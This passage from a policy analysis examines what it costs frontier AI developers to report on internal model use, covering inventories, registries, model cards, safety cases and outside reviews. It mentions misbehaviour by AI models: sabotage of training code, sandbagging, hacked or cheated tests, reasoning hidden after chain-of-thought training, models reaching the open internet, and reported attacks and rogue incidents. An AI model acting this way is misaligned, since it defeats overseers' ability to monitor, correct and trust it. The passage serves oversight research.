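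In Europe the company might also have to record whether a model is used solely for research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the Act's coverage of internal use as an open question, but Kwon and Casper see only a narrow exception, for systems developed and used solely for scientific research. To rely on this exception, a company would need to know that the model did nothing else, and a future flagship that it also meant to sell would probably not qualify.

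Anthropic's own policy uses yet another definition. Its risk reports must cover all public models, and internal models when the company decides that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company broke this policy. The dispute seems to be partly about how to treat an early release to launch partners.

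The invented company has to investigate all six models whichever definition it chooses. It can leave out the pay-and-travel assistant only once it knows what the assistant does, and the prototype only once it knows that nobody is running it. A narrow definition therefore saves much less time on finding the models than on writing the reports.

An outside reviewer may not need a full list of a developer's internal models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for access to their most capable internal model or models. Most developers could probably identify those without an inventory.

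### Building the list

Charnock and colleagues do not explain how a developer would build its inventory. The steps below are inferred from what the finished list would have to contain, not from any developer's account of its own procedure.

| Step | What staff would do | One-off or recurring |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a definition | Decide what counts as a model, a variant and an internal use | One-off, unless the law changes |
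| Collect records | Gather logs of training runs, stored weights, running services, access rights and evaluations | Finding and connecting the sources is one-off; new records keep arriving |
| Match entries | Link the records that refer to the same weights | One-off for existing models; recurs with each new one |
| Resolve conflicts | Find out why records disagree and correct them | A backlog at first; recurs when new errors appear |
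| Assign owners | Name a person who answers for each entry | Once per model, and again when people change jobs |
| Record uses and safeguards | List tasks, permissions, filters and monitoring | Recurs whenever any of these change |
| Set a rule for updates | Decide which changes require a new or revised entry | Setting the rule is one-off; applying it recurs |

Matching records is hard because they can all be correct and still describe different versions of a model. Suppose a training log shows a run that ended in March, and storage holds 40 checkpoints from it. A service called "code-helper" runs a further fine-tuned version of checkpoint 37. The access system lets 600 employees use the service, and the safety team has test results for checkpoint 35. These records are all correct, but 600 employees can use a version that the safety team has never tested. The company must either test that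 version or explain why the earlier results still apply.

Staff also need to record which model each internal model came from. For distilled models, this may decide whether they count as frontier models. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) report in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that the European Commission's draft guidelines count the computing power used to train the teacher model towards the smaller model's total, while those of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, do not. Casper and his co-authors call this a loophole and cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training the model that helped to teach it.

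The entry for permissions also needs to be precise. Stix and colleagues suggest separating what a system can read, write and execute. A model that can change the training code is more dangerous than one that can only read it, and one that can put its changes into effect without human approval is more dangerous still. An entry that said only "has access to the code" would hide these differences.

Safeguards can vary between services that use the same model. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers, filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that the classifiers did not run on conversations with the company's contractors until April 2026. An inventory with one entry per model would probably have recorded the classifiers as present because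 they ran for customers, and so missed the gap for contractors. An inventory with one entry per service would have caught the gap only if someone had checked that the classifiers were running.

Reconstructing past use takes much more work than recording it at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases where models had reached the open internet. Anthropic scanned the transcripts in two stages and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for closer review. Even so, it found a January incident only in August. The search investigated what models had done, so it is weak evidence about the cost of an ordinary inventory. But a company that has not recorded which model ran where may need a smaller search of the same kind to compile its first list.

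Answering some of the questions that Charnock and colleagues propose would require a nearly complete inventory. For example, if a developer has not classified a few busy services, its figure for the share of computing that goes to internal models will be wrong. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking for the total number of internal deployments, but gave that question lower priority. A developer that doesn't report the total could therefore still have to do most of the counting to answer the other questions.

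How much of this work recurs depends partly on how the company sets it up. It could give every set of weights a permanent identifier and block any service whose model isn't in the inventory. Engineers would first have to change the company's storage, server and access systems, but later updates would be largely automatic. Alternatively, a few people could send round a spreadsheet each quarter. That would be cheaper to start, but they would have to redo much of the matching each time. Charnock and colleagues expect high setup costs and cheap later reports, which fits the first approach much better than the second.

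### Public registries and the problem of variants

People designing government registers of AI models have had to decide how many versions a developer should list. McKernon and colleagues propose national registries in which developers would enter each qualifying model before releasing it to the public. A model would qualify if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations or 10^14 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), or if it used at least 10^12 parameters when running. Models for dangerous fields such as biological weapons would qualify at only 10^23 operations.

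A separate entry for every version of a model would burden both developers and officials. Under the proposal, a developer would instead register a family of models together and give full details only for the most capable version on each measure, such as size or training computation. The idea comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a manufacturer register medicines together if they have the same active ingredient and differ only in dose.

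Developers would make a full submission for a new version only if it exceeded the previous best by a set amount (McKernon and colleagues suggest 20%) or was released a set time after the first registration. For other versions, they would report only the name. Developers would also confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues rejected quarterly updates, which they thought would create constant administrative pressure and add little useful information. California and New York have since made three months the default for internal-use summaries.

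The 20% rule has a weakness if officials always compare a new version with the one before it. A developer that made each version 15% larger than the last would never exceed the threshold, yet the fifth new version would be twice the size of the original. A limit on the age of an entry would eventually force a full submission. Delaney and colleagues recognize that many small changes to an internal model can add up to a much riskier system, and they rely on the quarterly report to catch this drift.

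Developers would also have a reason to put every model into one family, to minimize the number of full submissions. McKernon and colleagues would counter this by holding every member of a family to the requirements that apply to its most capable version. A developer that grouped a small, harmless model with a dangerous one would then have to protect both to the same standard.

Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when considering how to measure computing power. They note that two models that differ by a little fine-tuning often, but not always, behave alike, and that applying the same requirements to each may be impractical. They suggest that policymakers regulate developers or model families instead of individual models, but leave the details open.

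Grouping internal models into families would shorten the list but could hide the versions that matter most. A helpful-only copy is the same size as the public model and takes almost the same amount of computation to train, so under the 20% rule it would probably need only a name, unless an evaluation showed a jump in some dangerous ability. An internal inventory could use families to avoid repeating technical details if it kept separate entries for versions with different filters or permissions.

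The proposed registry would not supply that inventory, because it covers only models that developers release, while an internal-use report has to find the unreleased versions. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for example if it escapes control during testing or someone leaks its weights. They still chose to require registration at release because earlier information is less reliable and many versions never leave the company.

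Existing registers are mostly simpler. In China's, as McKernon and colleagues describe it, developers of certain algorithms must supply basic details and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. They consider the EU's register of high-risk systems mainly a directory of contacts. New York City began listing its agencies' algorithmic tools under a 2019 order. The first entries gave the agency, the tool's name, purpose and function, and the date it came into use. The city later asked for more, including details of the training data and whether the tool stored identifying information. When a regulator adds fields like these, staff have to go back through every existing entry and repeat part of the original work.

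### What federal agencies and banks found hard

Federal agencies' AI inventories are better evidence of what goes wrong, because an outside auditor has checked them. Under a 2020 executive order, agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on the inventories of 23 agencies for the 2022 fiscal year. Twenty agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses in total. Five of them had given complete information for every use, and the other fifteen had gaps or errors in their inventories.

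Some agencies had left out required facts, such as a use's stage of development. Two had listed things that later turned out not to be AI. More than a year after the end of the fiscal year the inventories described, errors remained, and GAO told fifteen agencies to correct their inventories.

A review of an AI inventory can miss entries that are wrongly classed as AI. GAO found in February 2024 that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, one of which officials said was not AI. The department reviewed entries before adding them, but it did not check whether each one had been correctly classed as AI.

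The lists also grew quickly. A later GAO review of eleven agencies found that reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, including an increase in generative AI uses from 32 to 282. An agency whose list doubled in a year may have found the second inventory as much work as the first, even with the definitions and forms already in place.

These findings measure errors and entries, not hours of work, and the task is easier for a frontier developer than for a federal department in some ways and harder in others. A developer builds its own models, so it has training logs and can inspect the weights, whereas an agency may have bought software without knowing exactly what is inside. The developer's engineers can also automate much of the matching. But a developer can produce a new checkpoint in hours and move a service to it the same day, while the uses an agency lists may last for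 years.

Banks have kept model inventories for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of models that banks use for tasks such as pricing loans and estimating losses. The agencies asked each bank to keep information on models in use, in development and recently retired. Separate business lines could hold their own lists, but someone had to maintain one for the whole firm.

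The supervisors wanted a bank to record what each model was for, how staff used it, any restrictions on that use, where its inputs came from, who was responsible for it, when it was last updated and when someone had last checked that it worked. Most of these fields would suit a frontier developer. Recording both intended and actual use would be especially valuable, because an employee can put a general-purpose model to a new use by writing a different prompt.

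The guidance shows what supervisors thought a good inventory should contain, not whether banks' lists were accurate or inexpensive to maintain. A bank's model typically turns a fixed set of inputs into a number for a defined purpose, so its owner can describe its use in a sentence and expect that description to stay accurate for some time. An internal coding agent's tasks can change, so its owner would have to find out what it had been doing since the last inventory entry.

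## Reusing model cards and safety cases

Once a developer has listed its internal models, it has to answer questions about them, some of which it may have already answered in documents written for other reasons. This is largely why Charnock and colleagues expect later reports to be cheap. They chose their fifteen questions partly by looking at what developers already disclose in system cards, so some of the overlap is deliberate. How much a developer saves still depends on which questions overlap and whether last quarter's answers are still true.

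### Sorting the fifteen questions

The table gives the most likely source for each answer, judging by the published documents that Charnock et al. and Delaney et al. cite. The last column is an inference from the wording of each question. Monitorability is how reliably a person or program can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

| Question about internal models | Most likely source | Work for a later report |
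|---|---|---|
| How they relate to public models | System card | Add each new model |
| Scores on tests of AI research skill | System card | Test any version that has no scores |
| How their capabilities differ from public models' | System card | Compare again when either changes |
| Scores on misalignment and monitorability tests | System card | Test any version that has no scores |
| Kinds of task they do | Safety case or risk report | Update from usage records |
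| Safeguards in place | Safety case or risk report | Check that they still run |
| How the developer stress-tested the safeguards | Safety case or risk report | Test again after a material change |
| Prohibited uses | Safety case or risk report | Confirm or amend |
| Behaviours monitored and planned responses | Safety case or risk report | Confirm or amend |
| Rules and reporting channels for staff | Framework or staff policy | Confirm or amend |
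| How the developer reviews its practices | Framework or staff policy | Confirm or amend |
| Share of internal computing they use | New measurement | Recalculate |
| How long they run without human steering | New measurement | Take a new sample |
| Share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews | New measurement | Recount |
| Who has access | New measurement | Recount |

Developers could answer four of the fifteen questions from model cards, five from a safety case or risk report, and two from frameworks or staff policies. The remaining four need new measurements. A developer that writes all these documents starts with material for eleven answers. One that publishes cards and the framework required by law, but has never written a safety case or risk report, starts with material for six.

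The evidence that model cards already answer the four questions varies by card. Charnock and colleagues cite the 2026 cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro as sources for scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which supports one answer per card. The card for Claude Mythos Preview supports three, because it gives benchmark results, describes a large jump in cyber capabilities, and reports checks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). These are minimum counts, since the two papers cite each card only to support a specific point.

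The remaining card question is how internal models relate to public ones. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI describing GPT-5.4 mini and nano as smaller, faster variants of its flagship. Both variants are public, so the example shows that a developer will publish this kind of fact, but not that it has done so for its internal variants.

Reused scores may also become less informative to a regulator over time. Charnock and colleagues note that the most capable models may be close to the maximum score on both benchmarks, in which case a much better model would hardly score any higher. The developer would then need harder tests.

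The four new measurements vary in difficulty. For the share of computing, Charnock and colleagues let developers count computing operations, hours of chip time or tokens, averaged over the month before publication. The choice of unit can change the result a great deal. If internal models process 20% of the tokens in a company's own work, and each of those tokens takes five times as much computation as a token from any other model, internal models account for 56% of the computation. A one-month average also leaves out the first two months of the quarter.

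The developer would also have to decide which models to count as internal. Charnock and colleagues' table compares internal models with all others, but their text compares them with public models. A public model that staff use for sensitive work falls into both groups in the second comparison.

The autonomy question needs only a rough answer, since the options are seconds, minutes, hours or days. A developer with good logs could probably answer it from a sample of them. The developer should be able to get the number of people with access from its access system, if its inventory already links each service to a model.

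Human review of training-pipeline changes is harder to count. Someone has to decide which changes belong to the pipeline, who qualifies as an expert, and whether an engineer who approves an AI-written review has reviewed the change. Charnock and colleagues think it costs very little to provide these details. That is doubtful unless the company's code-review system already separates human approvals from automated ones.

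These measurements fit quite well with the expectation that reporting costs a lot to set up and little to repeat. A script that counts approvals in March can count them again in June. But a new model needs new tests, even if the developer has published a card for every earlier one. So the answers a developer can take from an existing source are not always the cheapest to keep current.

Charnock and colleagues also identify four questions that they think offer a large benefit for little burden. The questions cover which behaviours a developer monitors, how capabilities differ between internal and public models, which safeguards are in place, and what share of pipeline changes a human expert reviews. To limit the initial work, a company could answer the first three from existing documents and add the fourth once it had a reliable count.

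Delaney and colleagues' guide would require more new measurement. As evidence of how much models contribute to research, they suggest measures such as the share of real programming tasks in the company's own code that a model can solve, and the computing power spent on AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones. They also suggest staff surveys and controlled comparisons of people working with and without AI. They don't expect every report to include every item, but they expect a developer to explain what it leaves out.

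### When a card counts as the transparency report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) explicitly lets developers publish the required information as part of a larger document, "including a system card or model card", so they don't have to write a separate transparency report.

The card must still contain all seven items the statute requires of every frontier developer, and a large developer's card must contain four more.

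Most of these items are routine for a company that already writes long model cards, so the extra cost of the transparency report is probably small. It could be larger for a company whose cards contain little about risk.

The provision does not cover the confidential summary of internal-use risk. The statute puts the summary in a separate subdivision, which has no similar rule about model cards, and none of the eleven items mentions internal use. A developer may copy relevant passages from a model card into its summary, but it must still send the summary.

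Copying also carries some legal risk. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A passage that was true in April could be misleading in July if the company had since given the model new permissions. The company therefore has to check old text before reusing it, and that check is part of the marginal cost of each report.

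### Internal use between releases

Developers publish model cards when they release models, but internal use starts earlier and continues afterwards. A summary covering January to March 2026 would have included about five weeks of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, which the company announced a week after the quarter ended. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Under today's laws, two quarterly summaries could fall due in that time.

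Some internal models may never have a card. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic had no plans to release its "Model 2". The law does not require a card while only staff use a model, even if they use it for months. Sharing the model with outsiders does not trigger the transparency-report duty either, if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

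A model card can also become outdated after release. The developer's staff may start using the model to generate training data, or connect it to new tools. These changes don't affect customers, so they give the developer no commercial reason to revise the card.

OpenAI has acknowledged a related delay in reporting misalignment, meaning models acting in ways their developers did not intend. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company said it had often waited to combine several findings in one report, or had added them to the system cards of new models. It has since adopted a procedure for publishing such reports sooner. A quarterly summary that drew only on cards would have had the same delay.

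OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices fit the California law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI plans to write a single "Safety and Security Model Report" on each model the framework covers and use it as its transparency report under California's law. It also publishes details in system cards or other reports at launch.

The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around the company's oversight. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. For its most capable models, it will also consider every six months whether the report needs an update. It won't update the report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if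 a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

That schedule would provide text for only some quarterly summaries. Two of the four summaries each year would fall between the six-monthly checks, and a check may produce no new text. The exception for an imminent release also leaves a gap, since a company may use the more capable model most heavily in the month before its release.

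### How a safety case works

Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI and asked how a developer could show that its systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One of their four kinds of argument is that the system is completely unable to cause a catastrophe.

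A safety case has a claim, arguments for it, and evidence for each argument. The table sets out a very short case for a hypothetical company using a model to write changes to its own training code. The figures are invented, and the case is divided into Delaney and colleagues' three risk factors.

| Part of the case | Content | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In this use, the model is very unlikely to sabotage the training code unnoticed | A use that the claim does not cover |
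| Argument from means | The model cannot hide most harmful changes from reviewers | A more capable version |
| Evidence | Testers told it to plant flaws in 200 changes, and reviewers caught 194 | Reviewers who are less careful in ordinary work |
| Argument from motive | The model does not attempt sabotage when it seems to have the chance | Further training that alters its behaviour |
| Evidence | It attempted no sabotage in 5,000 honeypot tests | Signs that it recognises the tests |
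| Argument from opportunity | The model can propose changes but cannot put them into effect | New permissions |
| Evidence | Access settings, and logs of an engineer approving every change | Engineers who approve changes without reading them |

The company can estimate how much doubt the evidence leaves. When something never happens in 5,000 independent tests, its true rate is probably below 3 in 5,000, or 0.06% (an approximate 95% confidence limit). Reviewers missed 6 of the 200 planted flaws, or 3%. If the model is no better at hiding flaws when it acts on its own initiative, unnoticed sabotage should affect fewer than 0.06% × 3% = 0.0018% of changes, or about one in 55,000.

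The company would expect fewer than 0.2 instances of unnoticed sabotage at 10,000 changes a quarter, but the upper limit rises to nearly two at 100,000 changes. A tenfold increase in staff use could therefore make the safety case too weak, even if the model, its permissions and its test results stay the same. A system card would not normally show this, because it describes the model and not how much work the company gives it.

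Delaney and colleagues would have a developer argue that internal use poses no meaningfully greater risk than people already face from public AI systems and other tools, not prove that it poses zero risk. Much of the evidence would therefore consist of comparisons with public models, which developers would need to update when those models improve. Delaney and colleagues also want the report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion.

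Delaney and colleagues expect the argument from means to weaken first of the three, because models keep becoming more capable. The argument from opportunity lasts longer if the company regularly tests its controls by attacking them. They think motive will matter most in the long run, when a capable model with broad access could do harm if it tried. But motive is hard to measure, because models sometimes only pretend to share their developer's aims.

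A discovery can also weaken the safety case for a model that has not changed. Delaney and colleagues describe at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The incidents affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training might teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, so the developer would need to review any safety case that relied on reading it. Anthropic said it was uncertain how far the Mythos Preview incident had affected the final model's reasoning.

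A developer can reuse much of an earlier safety case. The list of threats, the structure of the argument and the description of company controls may carry over to the next model. Test results carry over only if the developer can explain why they still apply.

### Reporting again when the case fails

Delaney and colleagues propose a way to decide how much to reuse. If an internal system is riskier than anything the developer has released, the developer checks whether its previous safety case still holds. If it no longer holds, the developer has to update it. A developer with no previous case has to write one.

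Under their test, a case fails if the risk from means, motive or opportunity has increased since the last report. A significant and unforeseen safety or security incident should also lead to a new case. Within 14 days, the developer should send a comprehensive update if the change significantly invalidates the case, or a shorter update on the factors that changed if it invalidates only part of the case.

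If the safety case still holds, the developer checks whether three months have passed since its last report. A routine report may then largely reaffirm the case and update running figures such as access counts, security incidents and usage. The developer can also cite recent results from expensive tests instead of repeating them.

The table applies this to one year at a hypothetical company that has already built its inventory. The assumed times are 400 hours for a first safety case, 300 for an update after a big jump in capability, and 40 for a routine report. The update takes less time because some of the earlier text still applies.

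| Date | What has happened | What the company sends | Assumed hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Staff use Model A, which has no earlier case | Full safety case | 400 |
| 30 June | Nothing important has changed | Routine report that reaffirms the case | 40 |
| 24 August | The much more capable Model B went into use on 10 August | Comprehensive update | 300 |
| 30 September | Nothing important has changed since the update | Routine report | 40 |
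| 31 December | Nothing important has changed | Routine report | 40 |

The year takes 820 hours. After the first quarter, the average is 140 hours a quarter, although no quarter actually costs that amount: two cost 40 and the one with the jump costs 340. With no jump, all three would have cost 40. For this company, the average cost of a later quarter is:

average hours = 40 + 300 × average number of jumps per quarter

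The marginal cost per report therefore stays low only if capability jumps are rare. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic was using both Opus 4.6 and the more capable Mythos Preview internally, and by August it had an internal model more capable than Mythos 5. OpenAI's models that year ranged from GPT-5.3-Codex to the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Not every new version would invalidate a safety case, but an estimate of one jump a year looks low for these companies.

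Under Delaney and colleagues' test, the company could skip one routine report by restarting the reporting period after the August update. Its next report would then be due on 24 November. But under the default schedule in California and New York, the September report is still due.

Much of the August work is voluntary, because neither state requires a new safety case within 14 days of a jump. If the company would have written Model B's safety case anyway, those 300 hours would count as business as usual under the EU's cost method. The regulator's estimate for the third quarter might then be about 40 hours, even though staff worked 340.

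The 14-day limit could also be tight. Anthropic allowed 24 hours for testing Mythos Preview's alignment before making the model widely available to staff. A company that tests a model for weeks before internal use would have most of its evidence ready when the 14 days begin, but one that relies on a one-day check would have to collect more evidence while people were already using the model.

### Weaknesses of the trigger

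The first difficulty is that internal models change often. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies might rush their reports or report improperly if each important change creates new work. A developer could save effort by reporting several changes together, but staff would use the riskier system in the meantime.

Delaney and colleagues rely on the quarterly report to catch gradual drift. It can do so only if its author compares the current system with the one in the last full safety case, not just with the previous quarter's system. That comparison takes more work than writing a paragraph to reaffirm the safety case.

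The developer also judges for itself whether a change matters. It knows the system best, but it saves work, and perhaps embarrassment, by deciding that the old safety case still holds. The wording of existing criteria leaves plenty of room for that decision. Delaney and colleagues distinguish a case that has been "significantly" invalidated from one that has been partially invalidated, and OpenAI's framework uses the terms "reasonable grounds" and "material" change. California likewise leaves it to each large developer to describe in its framework when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

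An outsider who sees only the reports cannot easily tell whether a developer missed a trigger. Charnock and colleagues accept that the contents of reports are hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the reports against them. That argument is weaker for a missing report than for a false statement. The dispute over whether Anthropic's policy required it to publish a risk discussion of Mythos Preview shows that people can disagree about a trigger even when the policy is public.

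A developer could reduce the room for judgement with a simple written rule, such as requiring a new report whenever a model scores a set amount higher on a chosen test or gains permission to change training code. Staff would spend less time arguing about each case, but the rule would miss risks that nobody had thought to include. Charnock and colleagues leave more concrete triggers to future work.

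The trigger can also miss new uses. Suppose the model in the earlier example starts writing training data for the next model as well as proposing code changes. Its capabilities and behaviour are the same, and the company may decide that its overall risk has not increased. Under Delaney and colleagues' test, the company could then keep the old safety case. But its claim covers only sabotage of training code, and a reviewer who checks code changes will not see a subtle bias in the training data.

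Charnock and colleagues would therefore require developers to report any new use for privileged tasks, even if they think the previous safety case covers the risk. The extra text might be only a sentence or two, but the developer needs an up-to-date record of what each model does to write it. Keeping that record is a recurring cost that reusing safety cases does not remove.

### Which developers write safety cases and risk reports

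The prediction that later reports will be cheap applies to developers that already produce model cards, evaluation results and safety cases. Anthropic has published the most evidence that it does this. Charnock and colleagues cite three of its 2026 reports: a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, a company-wide risk report in February, and an alignment risk update on Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic published another risk report in August.

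These reports answer some of the fifteen questions directly. The April update described Mythos Preview as widely used inside the company during the later stages of its development, reported an average fourfold productivity gain for staff from the model, and described the 24-hour testing window. Delaney and colleagues drew many of their recommendations from Anthropic's reports, so the company would have to add relatively little to follow their guide, except on insider threats.

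Anthropic's main reports came out in February, April and August rather than quarterly. A summary at the end of June could have drawn on the April update, but someone would still have had to check whether anything had changed since. A public report also leaves out details that a regulator might want, so the company may have to add to the published text for the confidential version.

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases more recently. Its May framework already promised a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including conditions under which the justification might stop holding. That is close to a safety case with its own triggers. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement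 learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.)

OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework. It doubted that developers could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

The September guidelines would not have supplied an internal-use report. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. Still, a developer could reuse some of the recommended records as evidence about a model's motives or the strength of its monitoring. OpenAI suggested storing tamper-proof transcripts of what models do, tracking whether models recognise tests, and running live monitoring that can pause a training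 run.

By 18 November, OpenAI had said it had introduced safety cases. It described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also said it monitored all internal deployments in which models use tools. A review before internal deployment could produce much of the material for a quarterly summary, though OpenAI did not say whether each review includes a full safety case. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company has since said that outside assessments of models in training and internal use complement its safety cases.

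There is less evidence for other large developers. Charnock and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind model card for benchmark scores, but no internal-use risk report or safety case from Google, Meta or xAI. Those companies may write such documents privately. If they don't, they will have to build an argument as well as an inventory for their first serious internal-use report, and their setup costs will be higher than Anthropic's.

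OpenAI's timing also affects how an economist would count its costs. The company introduced safety cases after California's law took effect and after its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It attributed the stronger safeguards to the attack. If that is the main reason, the work is mostly business as usual and the law adds little cost. If OpenAI also had the quarterly summaries in mind, some of the cost is due to the law.

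Published documents do not show how many hours staff spent producing them. OpenAI's governance framework gives no staff time for its model reports, and Charnock and colleagues cite no such figure from any of the cards and risk reports they used. Page counts are a poor substitute because one line of test results may take weeks of work, and a page of company policy may be copied from the last report. To measure the saving from reuse, a developer would have to record how long its staff spend testing, writing and checking for each report, and note which of that work they would have done without the law.

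## Costs that recur with every report

A developer that can copy most of last quarter's text still has to test any new models, check that each statement is true and decide what outsiders may read. It may also have to open its records to an outside reviewer who verifies the report. Charnock and colleagues expect later reports to be cheap, but their expectation doesn't cover the cost of this verification, which could still be high.

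### Running the tests again

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They argue that developers run RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro for each release anyway, an argument that is strongest if the same tests stay useful from one report to the next. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

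Tests become more expensive to build as models improve, because the tasks have to be longer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current models can complete tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks. The test's makers have to either estimate how long a task takes people or measure it by paying programmers to do the task. If three programmers each attempted 20 tasks of 80 hours, the work would take 4,800 hours, almost as many as BIS expected the whole industry to spend on its reports in a year.

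Developers can share that cost, which arises once per set of tasks, not once per report. But when models can do nearly all the tasks, someone has to build a harder set. METR (2025) was extending its method for measuring performance on long tasks a year before Kinniment and colleagues' warning.

Someone also has to check the results. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the model had hacked the test or cheated in another way. A developer that reported the raw score would overstate what the model can do and miss evidence of misbehaviour. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks five times each and appears to succeed in half the attempts. If a reviewer needs 30 minutes to read each of those 50 transcripts, the check takes 25 hours, and the developer has to repeat it for every new model.

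Automated tests are cheaper to repeat once a company has the software to run them. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running many evaluations in the cloud. A developer with a similar platform would need little staff time to start a test on a new model, though it would still pay for the computing. Open-ended tasks are harder to automate, and an expert may have to judge the answers. METR has used eight such tasks, including one on how to mimic sunlight.

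### Legal review and sign-off

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a materially misleading statement. A check that lowers the chance of the maximum fine by one percentage point is therefore worth $10,000. That would pay for about 99 hours of legal work at $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists assumed for the state's privacy rules, or 10 hours at $1,000 an hour. A developer might well spend more to protect its reputation.

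Most of this checking recurs with every report. Suppose a routine report makes 60 factual statements, and an employee needs 20 minutes to confirm each one with the team responsible, or 20 hours in all. If four senior people then spend two hours each reading the report before they approve it, the total is 28 hours. Checks like these would account for most of the 40 hours that the hypothetical company described earlier spent on a routine report, and they would be needed even if the company reused existing text.

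A single sentence in a report can need careful thought. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

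The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. A lawyer could have noticed this only by reading the private analysis as well. Text from an earlier report would not have helped, because the estimate was new.

Developers may also have to keep more documents consistent with each other. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic planned to list its shares in November 2026. A listed company's lawyers would have to make sure that its risk reports don't contradict what it tells investors.

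### Redacting a report for publication

The summaries that developers send to California and New York are confidential, so redaction is a regular cost only for a developer that also publishes a version. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish one, and they suggest several ways to protect sensitive facts. A developer could describe its use of models in broad terms, give the details to regulators or to outsiders under non-disclosure agreements, or delay revealing how an internal model relates to public ones. A developer that delays has to review the withheld facts later and decide whether to release them.

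Facts that are harmless in one report may reveal more when compared with those in the next. Charnock and colleagues worry that competitors will speed up their own work if they see a developer shift a lot of its computing to internal models. Comparing figures from two quarters would show such a shift, even if one quarter's figure might not. Whoever redacts each report therefore needs to have read the previous one.

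When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR then had to write a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

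Deciding what to redact probably takes senior staff who understand the research, and their time is expensive. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that the redacted evidence was commercially sensitive and could have made the risks worse by showing other developers how to go faster.

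A quarterly summary would contain far less sensitive detail than METR's assessment, so redacting it should take less work. But a company that wants its public report to be credible also has to explain what it removed.

### What METR's reviews involved

METR's reviews are the best evidence of what verification involves, and they have varied widely in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, although METR made minor changes after the company commented. Since the report already existed, Anthropic probably had little to do beyond sharing it and reading the draft review.

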